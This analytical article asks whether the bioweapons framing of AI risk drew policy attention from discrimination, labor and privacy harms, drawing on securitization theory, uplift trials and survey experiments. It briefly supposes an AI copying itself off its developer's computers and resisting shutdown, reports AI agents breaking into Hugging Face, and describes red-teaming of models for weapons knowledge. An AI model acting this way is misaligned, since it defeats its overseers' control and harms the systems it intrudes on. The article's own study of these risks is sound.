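# Whether the weapons-of-mass-destruction frame crowded out other AI harms

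## What the weapons-of-mass-destruction frame is and how it entered AI policy

The weapons-of-mass-destruction frame, or weapons frame, presents the risks of artificial intelligence mainly as the danger that AI systems will help people make or use mass-casualty weapons, whether chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN). AI policy pays most attention to biological weapons. The frame became prominent in 2023, soon after the general public gained access to large language models (LLMs) through chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governments and AI companies have since used it to justify oversight of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Critics say the frame drew policy attention away from discrimination, job loss, surveillance and other harms. Its defenders reply that it won political support for overseeing frontier AI at all.

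### Three frames and three cases

The term "frame" comes from communication research. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable, so as to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage during the Cold War, which treated civil wars abroad as problems, blamed communist rebels for them, condemned the rebels as aggressors and recommended US support for the other side. A policy frame likewise defines what the problem is, who is responsible for it and what remedy fits.

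Selecting some aspects of an issue also means omitting others. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 72 percent of subjects chose a disease program described as saving 200 of 600 people, but only 22 percent chose the identical program when it was described by the 400 deaths. Yet he also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone who read it. A speech about bioweapons necessarily leaves out hiring discrimination, but reading the speech cannot show whether any official did less about hiring discrimination because of it.

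Debates about AI often run three frames together.

| Frame | Problem | Who is responsible | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons frame | A person uses AI to make or use a mass-casualty weapon | The attacker, and the developer who supplied the model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, refusals by the model, screening of DNA orders |
| Extinction frame | Humanity dies out, whatever the cause | Developers and governments that race ahead | Safety research, international agreement, limits on development |
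| National-security frame | A rival state or other hostile actor gains an advantage or attacks | Foreign adversaries, above all China | Export controls, protection against theft and hacking, faster development at home |

The best-known statement of the extinction frame is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published in May 2023. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) quotes the sentence, which calls on governments everywhere to give priority to preventing human extinction through AI, as they should with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not claim that AI would cause a pandemic or nuclear war, but the comparison makes the extinction frame easy to confuse with the weapons frame.

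The national-security frame is wider than the weapons-of-mass-destruction frame and can include bioweapons as one concern among several. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites as an example Vice President Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris AI summit about "hostile foreign adversaries" who turn AI into a weapon and use it for military, intelligence and surveillance purposes. A panel described in the House Intelligence Committee's *Congressman Brad Wenstrup Moderates Panel Discussion at the Ronald Reagan Institute* (2024) discussed both China's race for dominance in AI and biotechnology and non-state groups that might design bioweapons without much expertise.

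Suppose a terrorist asks a chatbot how to grow a pathogen. This is misuse, meaning that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, and the weapons frame fits it exactly. The national-security frame covers it as an attack on the state, and the extinction frame covers it if the pathogen could kill everyone. The case for restricting the chatbot depends largely on uplift, which is how much more the AI system helps a person do the harmful task than other tools, such as a search engine, would. If the terrorist could have learned as much from a library, that case is weak, but the case for controlling laboratory supplies is as strong as before.

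An AI system might copy itself out of its developer's computers and resist being shut down, without any person intending it. The likely cause would be misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The result would be loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. The extinction frame covers this case. The weapons frame covers it only if the system goes on to use a weapon, or if a test for weapons knowledge happens to reveal how capable the system is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classes CBRN risk as intentional and human-caused, and its measures against intentional harm include checks on customers and the detection of malicious users. Such measures do little if the model itself causes harm while serving an honest customer. For risks that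 arise from the AI itself, the paper lists other measures, such as making the activity of AI agents visible and building systems that do not act on their own.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Many people saw this as a loss of control. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) objects that talk of "rogue" agents presents a company's security failure as an unpredictable quirk of behavior, when ordinary law on cybersecurity and product safety already covered such failures.

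The last case is a hiring tool that ranks women or older applicants below others who are equally qualified. None of the three frames covers it, because the result may be unintended, the employer can switch the tool off at any time, and no state is under attack. The employer and the vendor are responsible, and the remedies are audits, discrimination law and compensation. An official who accepts the weapons frame can agree that such a tool is unjust, but the frame gives her no reason to act on it.

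### Securitization

Political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues, known as the Copenhagen School, used the term securitization for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a security threat. Stritzel (2007) quotes their definition of it as a successful speech act through which a political community comes to treat something as an existential threat to an object it values, and which enables a call for "urgent and exceptional measures". A speaker with some standing names the threat and the object in danger, usually the state. If the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can ask for measures that normal rules would forbid, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

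*Does Security exist outside of the speech act?*, published by E-International Relations, explains that calling something a security threat accomplishes nothing until the audience agrees. Theorists call the attempt to persuade that audience a securitizing move. The theory does not address whether the danger is real, and an audience may reject a real threat or accept a false one.

Some threats may be easier to turn into security issues than others. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people judge a technology they have used by their own experience, which competes with abstract warnings, while a threat nobody has encountered meets little resistance. Many people have applied for a job through software, for example, but hardly anyone has seen an engineered pathogen. If the argument is right, engineered pathogens were easier to establish as a security issue for reasons unrelated to the size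 of the risk. The argument remains a hypothesis drawn from psychology.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied the theory to the United States. They collected 25 official documents, public statements and articles, which they called "speech acts", from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations or experts, and two news outlets, CNN and the *New York Times*. They labeled passages using thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each code occurred and which codes occurred together. They then interpreted the counts in light of each text's political setting.

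Inside government they found two ways of talking about AI as a security matter. In the threat-based way, speakers name an enemy, stress urgency and justify exceptional measures. In the risk-based way, speakers describe diffuse future dangers and call for precaution, monitoring and regulation. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is mostly risk-based, with "regulation" making up 20.32 percent of its codings and "militarization" 1.60 percent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34 percent and "militarization" 10.67 percent, and China came up 696 times. Outside government, most of the technical and scientific texts described humanity as the object in danger, which is known in the theory as macrosecuritization.

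Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute threat-based talk to perceived competition between great powers and to the mandates of defense institutions. They attribute risk-based talk to administrative bodies that turn unusual worries into routine work and already have regulatory instruments. Scientists, they argue, drive macrosecuritization because their expertise lets them press governments about dangers that cross borders. The party in power may also matter, since threat-based texts came mostly from the first Trump administration and risk-based ones from the Biden administration, but the researchers call this evidence inconclusive.

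They argue that securitization widens the range of acceptable policy and moves resources and attention in one direction. They point to the growing role of the Department of Homeland Security, including its office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and to a congressional advisory commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project-style program to build artificial general intelligence. Such rivalry can make states less careful and agreement between them harder. Their main example of the opposite effect is bioweapons, where a state that makes its own developers limit what models can do in biology, or tightens the screening of DNA orders, also protects other countries. They prefer risk management within ordinary politics, and note that governments can require developers to report training and test results without securitization, since pharmaceutical and aviation regulators ask for similar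 things.

One of these consequences bears directly on crowding out. Threat-based securitization, they write, can direct resources to strategic interests "at the expense of other governmental priorities". This claim comes from the theory. The study counted words in 25 selected texts and did not examine budgets, staff or laws. Its published counts also do not separate CBRN weapons from other dangers. However, the code "security" occurred together with "adversary" 25 times and with "terrorism" only 7 times, which suggests that these texts más often presented the enemy as a rival than as a terrorist.

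A second text analysis also gives reason for caution. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms occur close together in official AI texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. In the American texts, the best-connected terms were "risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system", while the most influential by another measure were "education", "employment", "finance", "justice" and "health". "Safety" appeared near "robustness" and "reliability". Official vocabulary is a poor guide to enforcement, but the weapons frame evidently did not displace the language of rights and ordinary economic life from these documents.

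### The box of test tubes

The weapons frame reached the White House in the spring of 2023, when Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a small black box to a briefing for officials. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had provided the recipe.

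Rocco Casagrande ran Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm that the AI company Anthropic had approached to "red-team" its models, or deliberately attack them to find weaknesses. He described the work to the Senate in December 2023. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023), he reports that his team wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological weapons program and asked each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost all the questions correctly at least some of the time. Older versions did significantly worse, and Casagrande wrote that the team would probably have judged the risk low if it had done the study in 2022.

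Accounts of the demonstration differ. *Biological weapons from AI?* (Chemjobber, 2024), a post on a chemist's blog, quotes more of the Bloomberg report. In that report, the chatbot was Anthropic's Claude, and Casagrande turned to Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to buy the synthetic DNA. Dance (2026) wrote in the *New York Times* article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt put the questions to ChatGPT and filled the tubes himself, and that a colleague took them to the meeting. In both accounts, the materials were unassembled.

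The blog's author scornfully argued that synthetic DNA in a tube proves little and that university libraries probably hold more that is useful to a would-be attacker. The objection is reasonable, because the demonstration showed that a chatbot could name ingredients and an expert could buy them, but not that a novice could turn them into a virus. The demonstration still seems to have been persuasive. According to a February 2026 commentary published by RAND, the research organization, the prop sent security officials "a powerful message". In securitization theory, the briefing was a securitizing move, with a weapons expert as speaker and White House staff as audience.

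Evidence of uplift was much weaker than the warnings about it. Casagrande told the Senate about an experiment by RAND and Gryphon in which teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with an LLM and some with only the internet. The LLM teams did significantly better on the operational side of their plans, but there was no significant difference on the scientific side. There were few teams, and he called the result preliminary and said that no sufficiently large comparison yet existed. He also warned against seeing AI safety through "a narrow lens", meaning that developers should also guard against other misuses of biology, such as causing an ecosystem to collapse or harming an ethnic minority.

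### From the briefing to the accord

Policy followed within months. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted White House guidelines on safe AI. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about AI and bioweapons, as Kasperowicz reported for Fox News Digital. By November, Semafor had published *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

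Biden's executive order came between the two, on October 30. In a 2024 letter, members of the U.S. Congress singled out its section 4.4, on risks "at the Intersection of AI and CBRN Threats", and supported its plan to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The order also called for a study of AI and biological risk. According to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, the study would cover models trained on biological data and ways AI could reduce the danger. But CBRN was one part of a long order, whose aims also included privacy, equity and civil rights, according to *Cyber Shadows* (2025). The first international AI safety summit followed a few days later in Britain, according to the same source.

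The second Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the requirement to use screened DNA ended too. That year the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The weapons frame still outlasted the change of government. RAND's commentary cites defensive measures in America's AI Action Plan and the priority that Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review gave to chemical and biological defense. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI models named four systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Chin lists them as CBRN, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation.

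Talk of bioweapons did not always bring staff or money even for biodefense. About 30 biosecurity specialists worked in the White House at the end of Biden's term, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), which summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation. Under Trump, at times nobody worked on the subject full time. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) describes the attempt in August 2026 to repair the loss. UNN's summary also attributes the administration's new interest in controlling unreleased models to their demonstrated ability to hack computer networks, a concern that fits the national-security frame but does not involve pathogens. An executive order on AI had already appeared by early June, according to mattsbiodefense (2026) in the biosecurity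 newsletter *Five Things*.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models, and Amodei urged the UN Security Council to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. In one case, described in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the work was apparently meant for a military research institute, and Anthropic could not tell whether the purpose was a weapon. Soon afterwards President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers biosecurity among other risks. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) objects that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide what the safeguards are and when a risk is serious enough to act on. He also points out that an attacker using AI still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory,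 and that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January.

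## The argument that other harms were crowded out, and what would prove it

### The critics' texts

Critics began to complain of distraction in 2023, as the weapons frame was reaching the White House, but most were objecting to the extinction frame. In June, at the digital rights conference RightsCon, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned whether fears of extinction deserved serious attention. She regarded them as a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the discussion to return to known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and the loss of privacy. An editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collect these statements and test the reasoning behind them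 in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. In October 2023, more than 100 civil society organizations and experts wrote to the British prime minister that his AI safety summit dwelt on remote existential risks and left out the workers and communities AI already affected.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay published the same year by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explained how this distraction would happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves notice, so a society's attention tends to concentrate on one issue. Making extinction risk a global priority therefore "necessarily implies that we will divert attention and resources" from workers, privacy, biased decision-making and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments.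 The essay did not attack the weapons frame, however. It called mass death from the misuse of ordinary AI "a real possibility" and listed pandemics and nuclear war among the pressing matters that talk of extinction might displace.

The phrase "visibility gap" comes from Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. It refers to a gap between the harms that researchers have documented and the dangers that leading governance initiatives discuss, and the paper names the British summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 academic papers and sorted the harms they found into 14 categories, from individual injuries to damage to the biosphere. A substantial part of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. The review measures only the research side of the gap.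 They did not count what delegates discussed or what governments spent, so the policy side depends on their own description of the two initiatives. Their target is "global catastrophic or existential risks", a category broad enough to include bioweapons, but the example they quote is the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, makes the related complaint that people who define AI safety by the catastrophes of artificial general intelligence "de-center" bias, privacy, misinformation and economic and environmental harm, all of which a wider definition would include. This complaint too is about a focus on extinction and human disempowerment, and it concerns what counts as AI safety research, not budgets or laws.

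Some critics of the weapons frame dispute the evidence behind it. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the evidence did not support the popular concern. They listed where policymakers had taken up the concern anyway, including the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, Biden's executive order, the EU AI Act and the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. They did not claim that discrimination or labor policy had suffered as a result. They called for better research on biological risk, with more attention to specialized biological models and to the steps between information and attack.

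Writers who allege crowding out mostly blame the extinction frame, while critics of the weapons frame mostly object to it on other grounds. The two complaints overlap at the summits. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the risks of biological weapons had "taken centre stage" there, so a critic who objected to the summits' agenda was objecting in part to the weapons frame, even if she didn't name it. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that one of the two usual routes to extinction in this literature is misuse, above all of biological and chemical weapons. Even so, evidence that talk of rogue superintelligence distracts people from other harms would not show that talk of pathogens does.

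### The argument in premises

None of these texts states the whole case against the weapons frame. Put together, they yield an argument with four premises:

1. Attention, money, staff and legislative time for AI are limited.
2. The weapons frame took a large share of them.
3. Other harms received less than they would have received without the frame.
4. The loss was out of proportion to the evidence for the weapons danger.

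The first three premises together amount to crowding out. The last premise is needed to make this a criticism, because a government that moves staff to a well-proven danger may be doing its job.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the version about extinction, which they call the Distraction Argument. On their reading, critics claim that talk of existential risk has four effects that distract from present harm: more hype and investment, the dominance of technology executives in policy debate, companies steering discussion toward the future, and legislation about future systems. The philosophers ask whether each effect occurred, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone if it did occur. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than fear of extinction does.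 Executives are prominent because they are rich and powerful, and those in the tobacco and energy industries used that position to play risks down. Companies also react to present embarrassments, as Google did in February 2024 when it took its Gemini image generator offline because of inaccurate and biased pictures.

They conclude that the evidence largely does not support the argument, though they concede that some distraction is possible. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. The paper's questions about causation are still good ones, and they apply equally to the weapons frame.

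### Whether attention is limited

Researchers have tested two precise forms of the claim that attention is limited. Agenda-setting research studies how news coverage of an issue affects how important the public thinks it is. In 1992 the communication scholar Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory in which one issue can rise on the public agenda only if another falls, because news space and people's time are fixed. He tested it on American coverage and opinion about the Gulf War, the recession and the federal budget deficit, and found that the issues did compete.

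Part of that result may come from the way pollsters ask. They usually ask for the most important problem facing the country, so a person who answers "the war" can't also name the deficit, even if it troubles her a great deal. In studies of German television, Hans-Bernd Brosius and Hans Mathias Kepplinger found that a few "killer" issues drove others out, some issues were frequent victims, and many rose and fell without much effect on others. Since the zero-sum rule holds only for some pairs of issues, we can't assume that it holds for pathogens and hiring bias.

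The psychologist Elke Weber and her colleagues proposed that individuals have a "finite pool of worry", so that growing concern about one danger reduces concern about others. They found that a forecast that raised Argentine farmers' worry about the climate lowered their worry about politics, although the political situation had not changed. The hypothesis did poorly in a harder test during the COVID-19 pandemic. A survey of British residents in 2019 and again in June 2020 found no fall in concern about climate change. A later study that Weber helped to write found better support for a finite pool of attention than for a finite pool of worry. During the pandemic, people posted and read less about the climate but did not become less worried about it.

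In AI policy, a minister may be as worried about surveillance after a briefing on bioweapons as she was before it, and still have no time to work on it. The limit on time is firmest inside an organization with a fixed budget, where an evaluator who spends March on virology questions cannot spend that month on hiring tools. It is much weaker for a government as a whole, which can create a new body with new money.

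Defenders of work on catastrophic risk often go further and argue that worries about AI are complements, meaning that concern about one harm raises concern about others. On this view, a legislator who learns that a chatbot may help a poisoner becomes more willing to believe that another system treats job applicants unfairly, and a law that requires developers to report their tests can serve both concerns. Swoboda and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that attention to existential risk has raised attention to other risks. Survey experiments, which a later section describes, have tested the idea on individual opinions.

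Concerns that complement each other in people's minds can still lead to disagreement about remedies. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of data governance, where someone worried about present bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think the effort useless. In a sharper example from Richards and colleagues, limits on the open release of models make sense to someone who fears that a dangerous system will spread, but they may obstruct rules that promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Those limits are also a natural remedy under the weapons frame, so here a conflict could arise even if attention were unlimited.

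### How large a share the frame took

Anyone who claims that the weapons frame took a large share has to specify what it took a share of. The share was plainly large at the summits and in developers' testing for dangerous capabilities. Peppin and colleagues note that Biden's order set a lower threshold of computing power for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so smaller models of this kind came under scrutiny. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were again expanding biological testing and access controls in 2026. Britain also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, and placed it within a wider £165 million national initiative, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

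The share looks smaller in AI policy as a whole, as the text analysis by Guo and Zhang suggested. Even Biden's order dealt with fraud, disinformation and lost jobs alongside weapons. Swoboda and colleagues defend even the summits by comparing them to a climate summit, which gives priority to warming over habitat loss. They argue that nobody expects a meeting of governments about global dangers to cover everything. That defense works only if some other forum of similar weight deals with the harms the summits leave out.

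The British money also shows why a large share need not take funding from other harms. The lab's purposes include faster development of medicines and vaccines. The companies committed their money to biological work, and there is no sign that they would have given £200 million to study automated hiring instead. The government's £100 million is more likely to have displaced other work, since the Treasury could have spent it on something else, though that might have been a hospital rather than another part of AI policy.

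### Shares, levels and the counterfactual

Suppose newspapers in one country publish 100 items about the risks of AI in a year, and 40 of them concern bias. Two years later they publish 300 items, of which 60 concern bias and 150 concern weapons. A critic of the weapons frame can correctly say that the share of items about bias has halved, from 40 to 20 percent, while a defender can correctly say that their number has grown by half, from 40 to 60. Neither comparison is evidence about crowding out, because that depends on whether the newspapers would have published more than 60 items about bias without the weapons frame.

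We don't know how many items on bias the newspapers would have published in the second year if the weapons frame had never become prominent. The table compares the observed 60 with three invented values for that number.

| What would have happened without the weapons frame | Bias items without it | Bias items observed | Effect of the frame on bias coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors would have covered bias just as much and printed fewer items on AI | 60 | 60 | None |
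| Public interest after ChatGPT would have gone largely to bias | 90 | 60 | 30 items crowded out |
| AI would have stayed a specialist subject with few reporters | 45 | 60 | 15 items gained |

A researcher counting newspaper coverage would find the same numbers in all three cases. Critics usually cite shares of attention, such as catastrophic risk dominating a summit or a year's headlines. The usual rebuttal cites absolute levels. Swoboda and colleagues, for example, point to search data and continued funding for AI ethics organizations as signs that interest in present harms has grown or held steady. This evidence refutes the claim that officials and journalists abandoned the subject. But AI as a whole became far more prominent after 2022, so if attention to a harm only held steady, it may have missed growth that it would otherwise have had.

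Nobody can observe how other AI harms would have been handled without the weapons frame, but researchers can approximate this by comparing two countries, agencies or companies that were similar until one adopted the frame. They can also check whether posts moved from one team to another within a fixed budget. Minutes or a memorandum in which officials cite weapons work as the reason for dropping something else would be stronger evidence, although officials seldom write such things down and may not give their real reasons. Timing helps mainly by ruling out causes. For example, a program that shrank in 2021 did not shrink because of a frame that became prominent in 2023. Newspaper counts measure only coverage, so researchers need separate comparisons for money, staff and legal duties.

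### The evidence for the weapons danger

For the frame's first two years, critics had good grounds for calling it disproportionate. Peppin and colleagues found that, of the three studies comparing a language model with the internet alone, two reported no statistically significant uplift and Anthropic's reported a "minor uplift" of unclear significance. All three involved Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific. An early student exercise that had caused alarm had no comparison group using the internet. None of the studies tested laboratory work.

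The most careful test of hands-on work came later, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on harmless tasks that imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

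The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The group with models had a higher success rate on cell culture, 68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent, but that difference fell just short of significance. Participants with models also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that access to a language model multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely and a large one unlikely, but there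 may be no benefit.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also showed how misleading tests on a computer can be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone on eight sets of on-screen, biosecurity-related problems, and that they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. In the laboratory trial, participants in both groups rated YouTube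 as more helpful than any single language model.

Models have improved since mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the newer ones. The available evidence is their developers' judgment, mostly in system cards, which are company reports on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at the same level, and later Claude Sonnet 5.5. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise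 lack the ability.

A company that grades its own products has reasons both to exaggerate their power and to play down their danger, so its judgments need outside checks. MCNAIR independently reviewed the finding that Mythos 5.1 stays below CB-2 and highlighted how much it depends on evaluations by human experts. OpenAI's tests have also become more elaborate. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone, using harmless stand-in organisms. The workflow is simulated, so the test cannot measure manual skill.

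Cases of real use point to the same shift from weak models to strong ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic told reporters that Claude Opus 4, from the generation that Hong's participants used, could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but that this was no longer true of its newer models. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes one of the five biological cases that the company disclosed in September 2026, in which a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu. Safety classifiers had restricted the researcher to weaker models, which the company estimated gave only limited uplift.

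Whether the attention was disproportionate therefore depends on the date. It was large relative to the thin evidence available by 2023 or 2024. By 2026 the evidence was stronger for trained and well-funded actors, but still weak for the lone novice often mentioned in speeches. Defenders can also say that policymakers should weigh how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is, and that safeguards have to exist before the capable model does. That is a fair reply for a danger on the scale of a pandemic, where the harm would be enormous but finite. It still requires some estimate of likelihood, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that experts cannot agree on one because successful biological attacks are very rare and people who want to commit one seldom have the skill.

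### Four rival causes

Even a proven loss would not show that the weapons frame caused it, because at least three other causes could have produced it, and each should leave a different pattern. One is hostility to "woke" AI, the view among some American conservatives that work on bias and misinformation is a way of building left-wing opinions into machines. Another is deregulation, together with pressure from companies that do not want costly duties. The third is that institutions tend to work on what they can measure. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues attribute the visibility gap to power, "private interests, and geopolitical priorities", and they stress that indirect harms often stay hidden or appear only after years.

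| Cause | When losses should begin | Which harms should lose | What should happen to work on weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons frame | From 2023, as the frame spreads | Those that share staff, money or legislative time with weapons work | It grows as they shrink |
| Hostility to "woke" AI | When officials who hold this view take office, in the United States in January 2025 | Bias, discrimination and misinformation, but not harms without a partisan charge | It continues |
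| Deregulation and industry pressure | When a costly rule is close to adoption | Any harm whose remedy is a binding duty | Binding duties weaken, while voluntary testing survives |
| Ease of measurement | Before 2023, and under any government | Slow and diffuse harms, such as damage to working conditions | It grows where a test yields a score |

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues report that he did so partly because he feared it would burden the state's AI companies. If concern about catastrophe had been crowding out other harms, one would expect the reverse. The veto is much more consistent with industry pressure, although one governor's decisions in one year prove little about other governments.

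It can be hard to tell whether a company tests for weapons risk because of the weapons frame or because the tests are easy to run, since it can put hundreds of virology questions with known answers to a model overnight. Bias helps separate the two explanations because researchers have also built many automated tests for biased output. If a developer drops those tests but keeps the virology questions, difficulty of measurement doesn't explain the choice well. Changes in working conditions or in the balance of political power have no such tests, so a developer might have neglected them even if no one had ever mentioned pathogens. Weapons risk isn't easy to measure either, because the virology questions are only a proxy for it, and the wet-lab trial found that they overstated what novices could do at a bench.

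The hardest case to interpret is an agency that closes its bias team in 2025 and keeps its biosecurity team, because either the weapons frame or hostility to "woke" AI would explain it. To distinguish between them, a researcher would check whether the vacant posts went to biosecurity, whether the order to close the team gave an ideological reason, and whether work on a less partisan harm, such as fraud, was cut at the same time. She would also look for a country where officials had heard the same warnings about pathogens but no government hostile to "woke" AI had come to power. The two causes can also work together. An official who dislikes fairness rules but does not want to abolish the agency may close the bias team and use the threat of bioweapons to justify keeping the agency open.

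## Whether catastrophic warnings lower concern about other harms

The distraction hypothesis is that hearing about catastrophic AI risk lowers people's concern about present harms. For example, warnings about bioweapons could weaken action on biased hiring tools by making people worry less about bias. This is only one way crowding out could happen, but researchers can test it better than any other part of the argument because they can randomly assign who hears a warning.

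### The survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported the main test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the research platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded their predictions in advance.

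Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that tone and political slant would not differ between groups. They describe the existential-risk narrative as one in which AI systems escape human control, with possibly catastrophic results. Their immediate risks include biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

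Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February the main question was how likely AI was to cause a given problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this "capability" question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The June study used all three questions.

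The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. This matters for the test because a warning that had no effect on readers would be unlikely to distract them from other harms.

The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted value corrects for the number of hypotheses tested.

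| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| May | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May | Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| June | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
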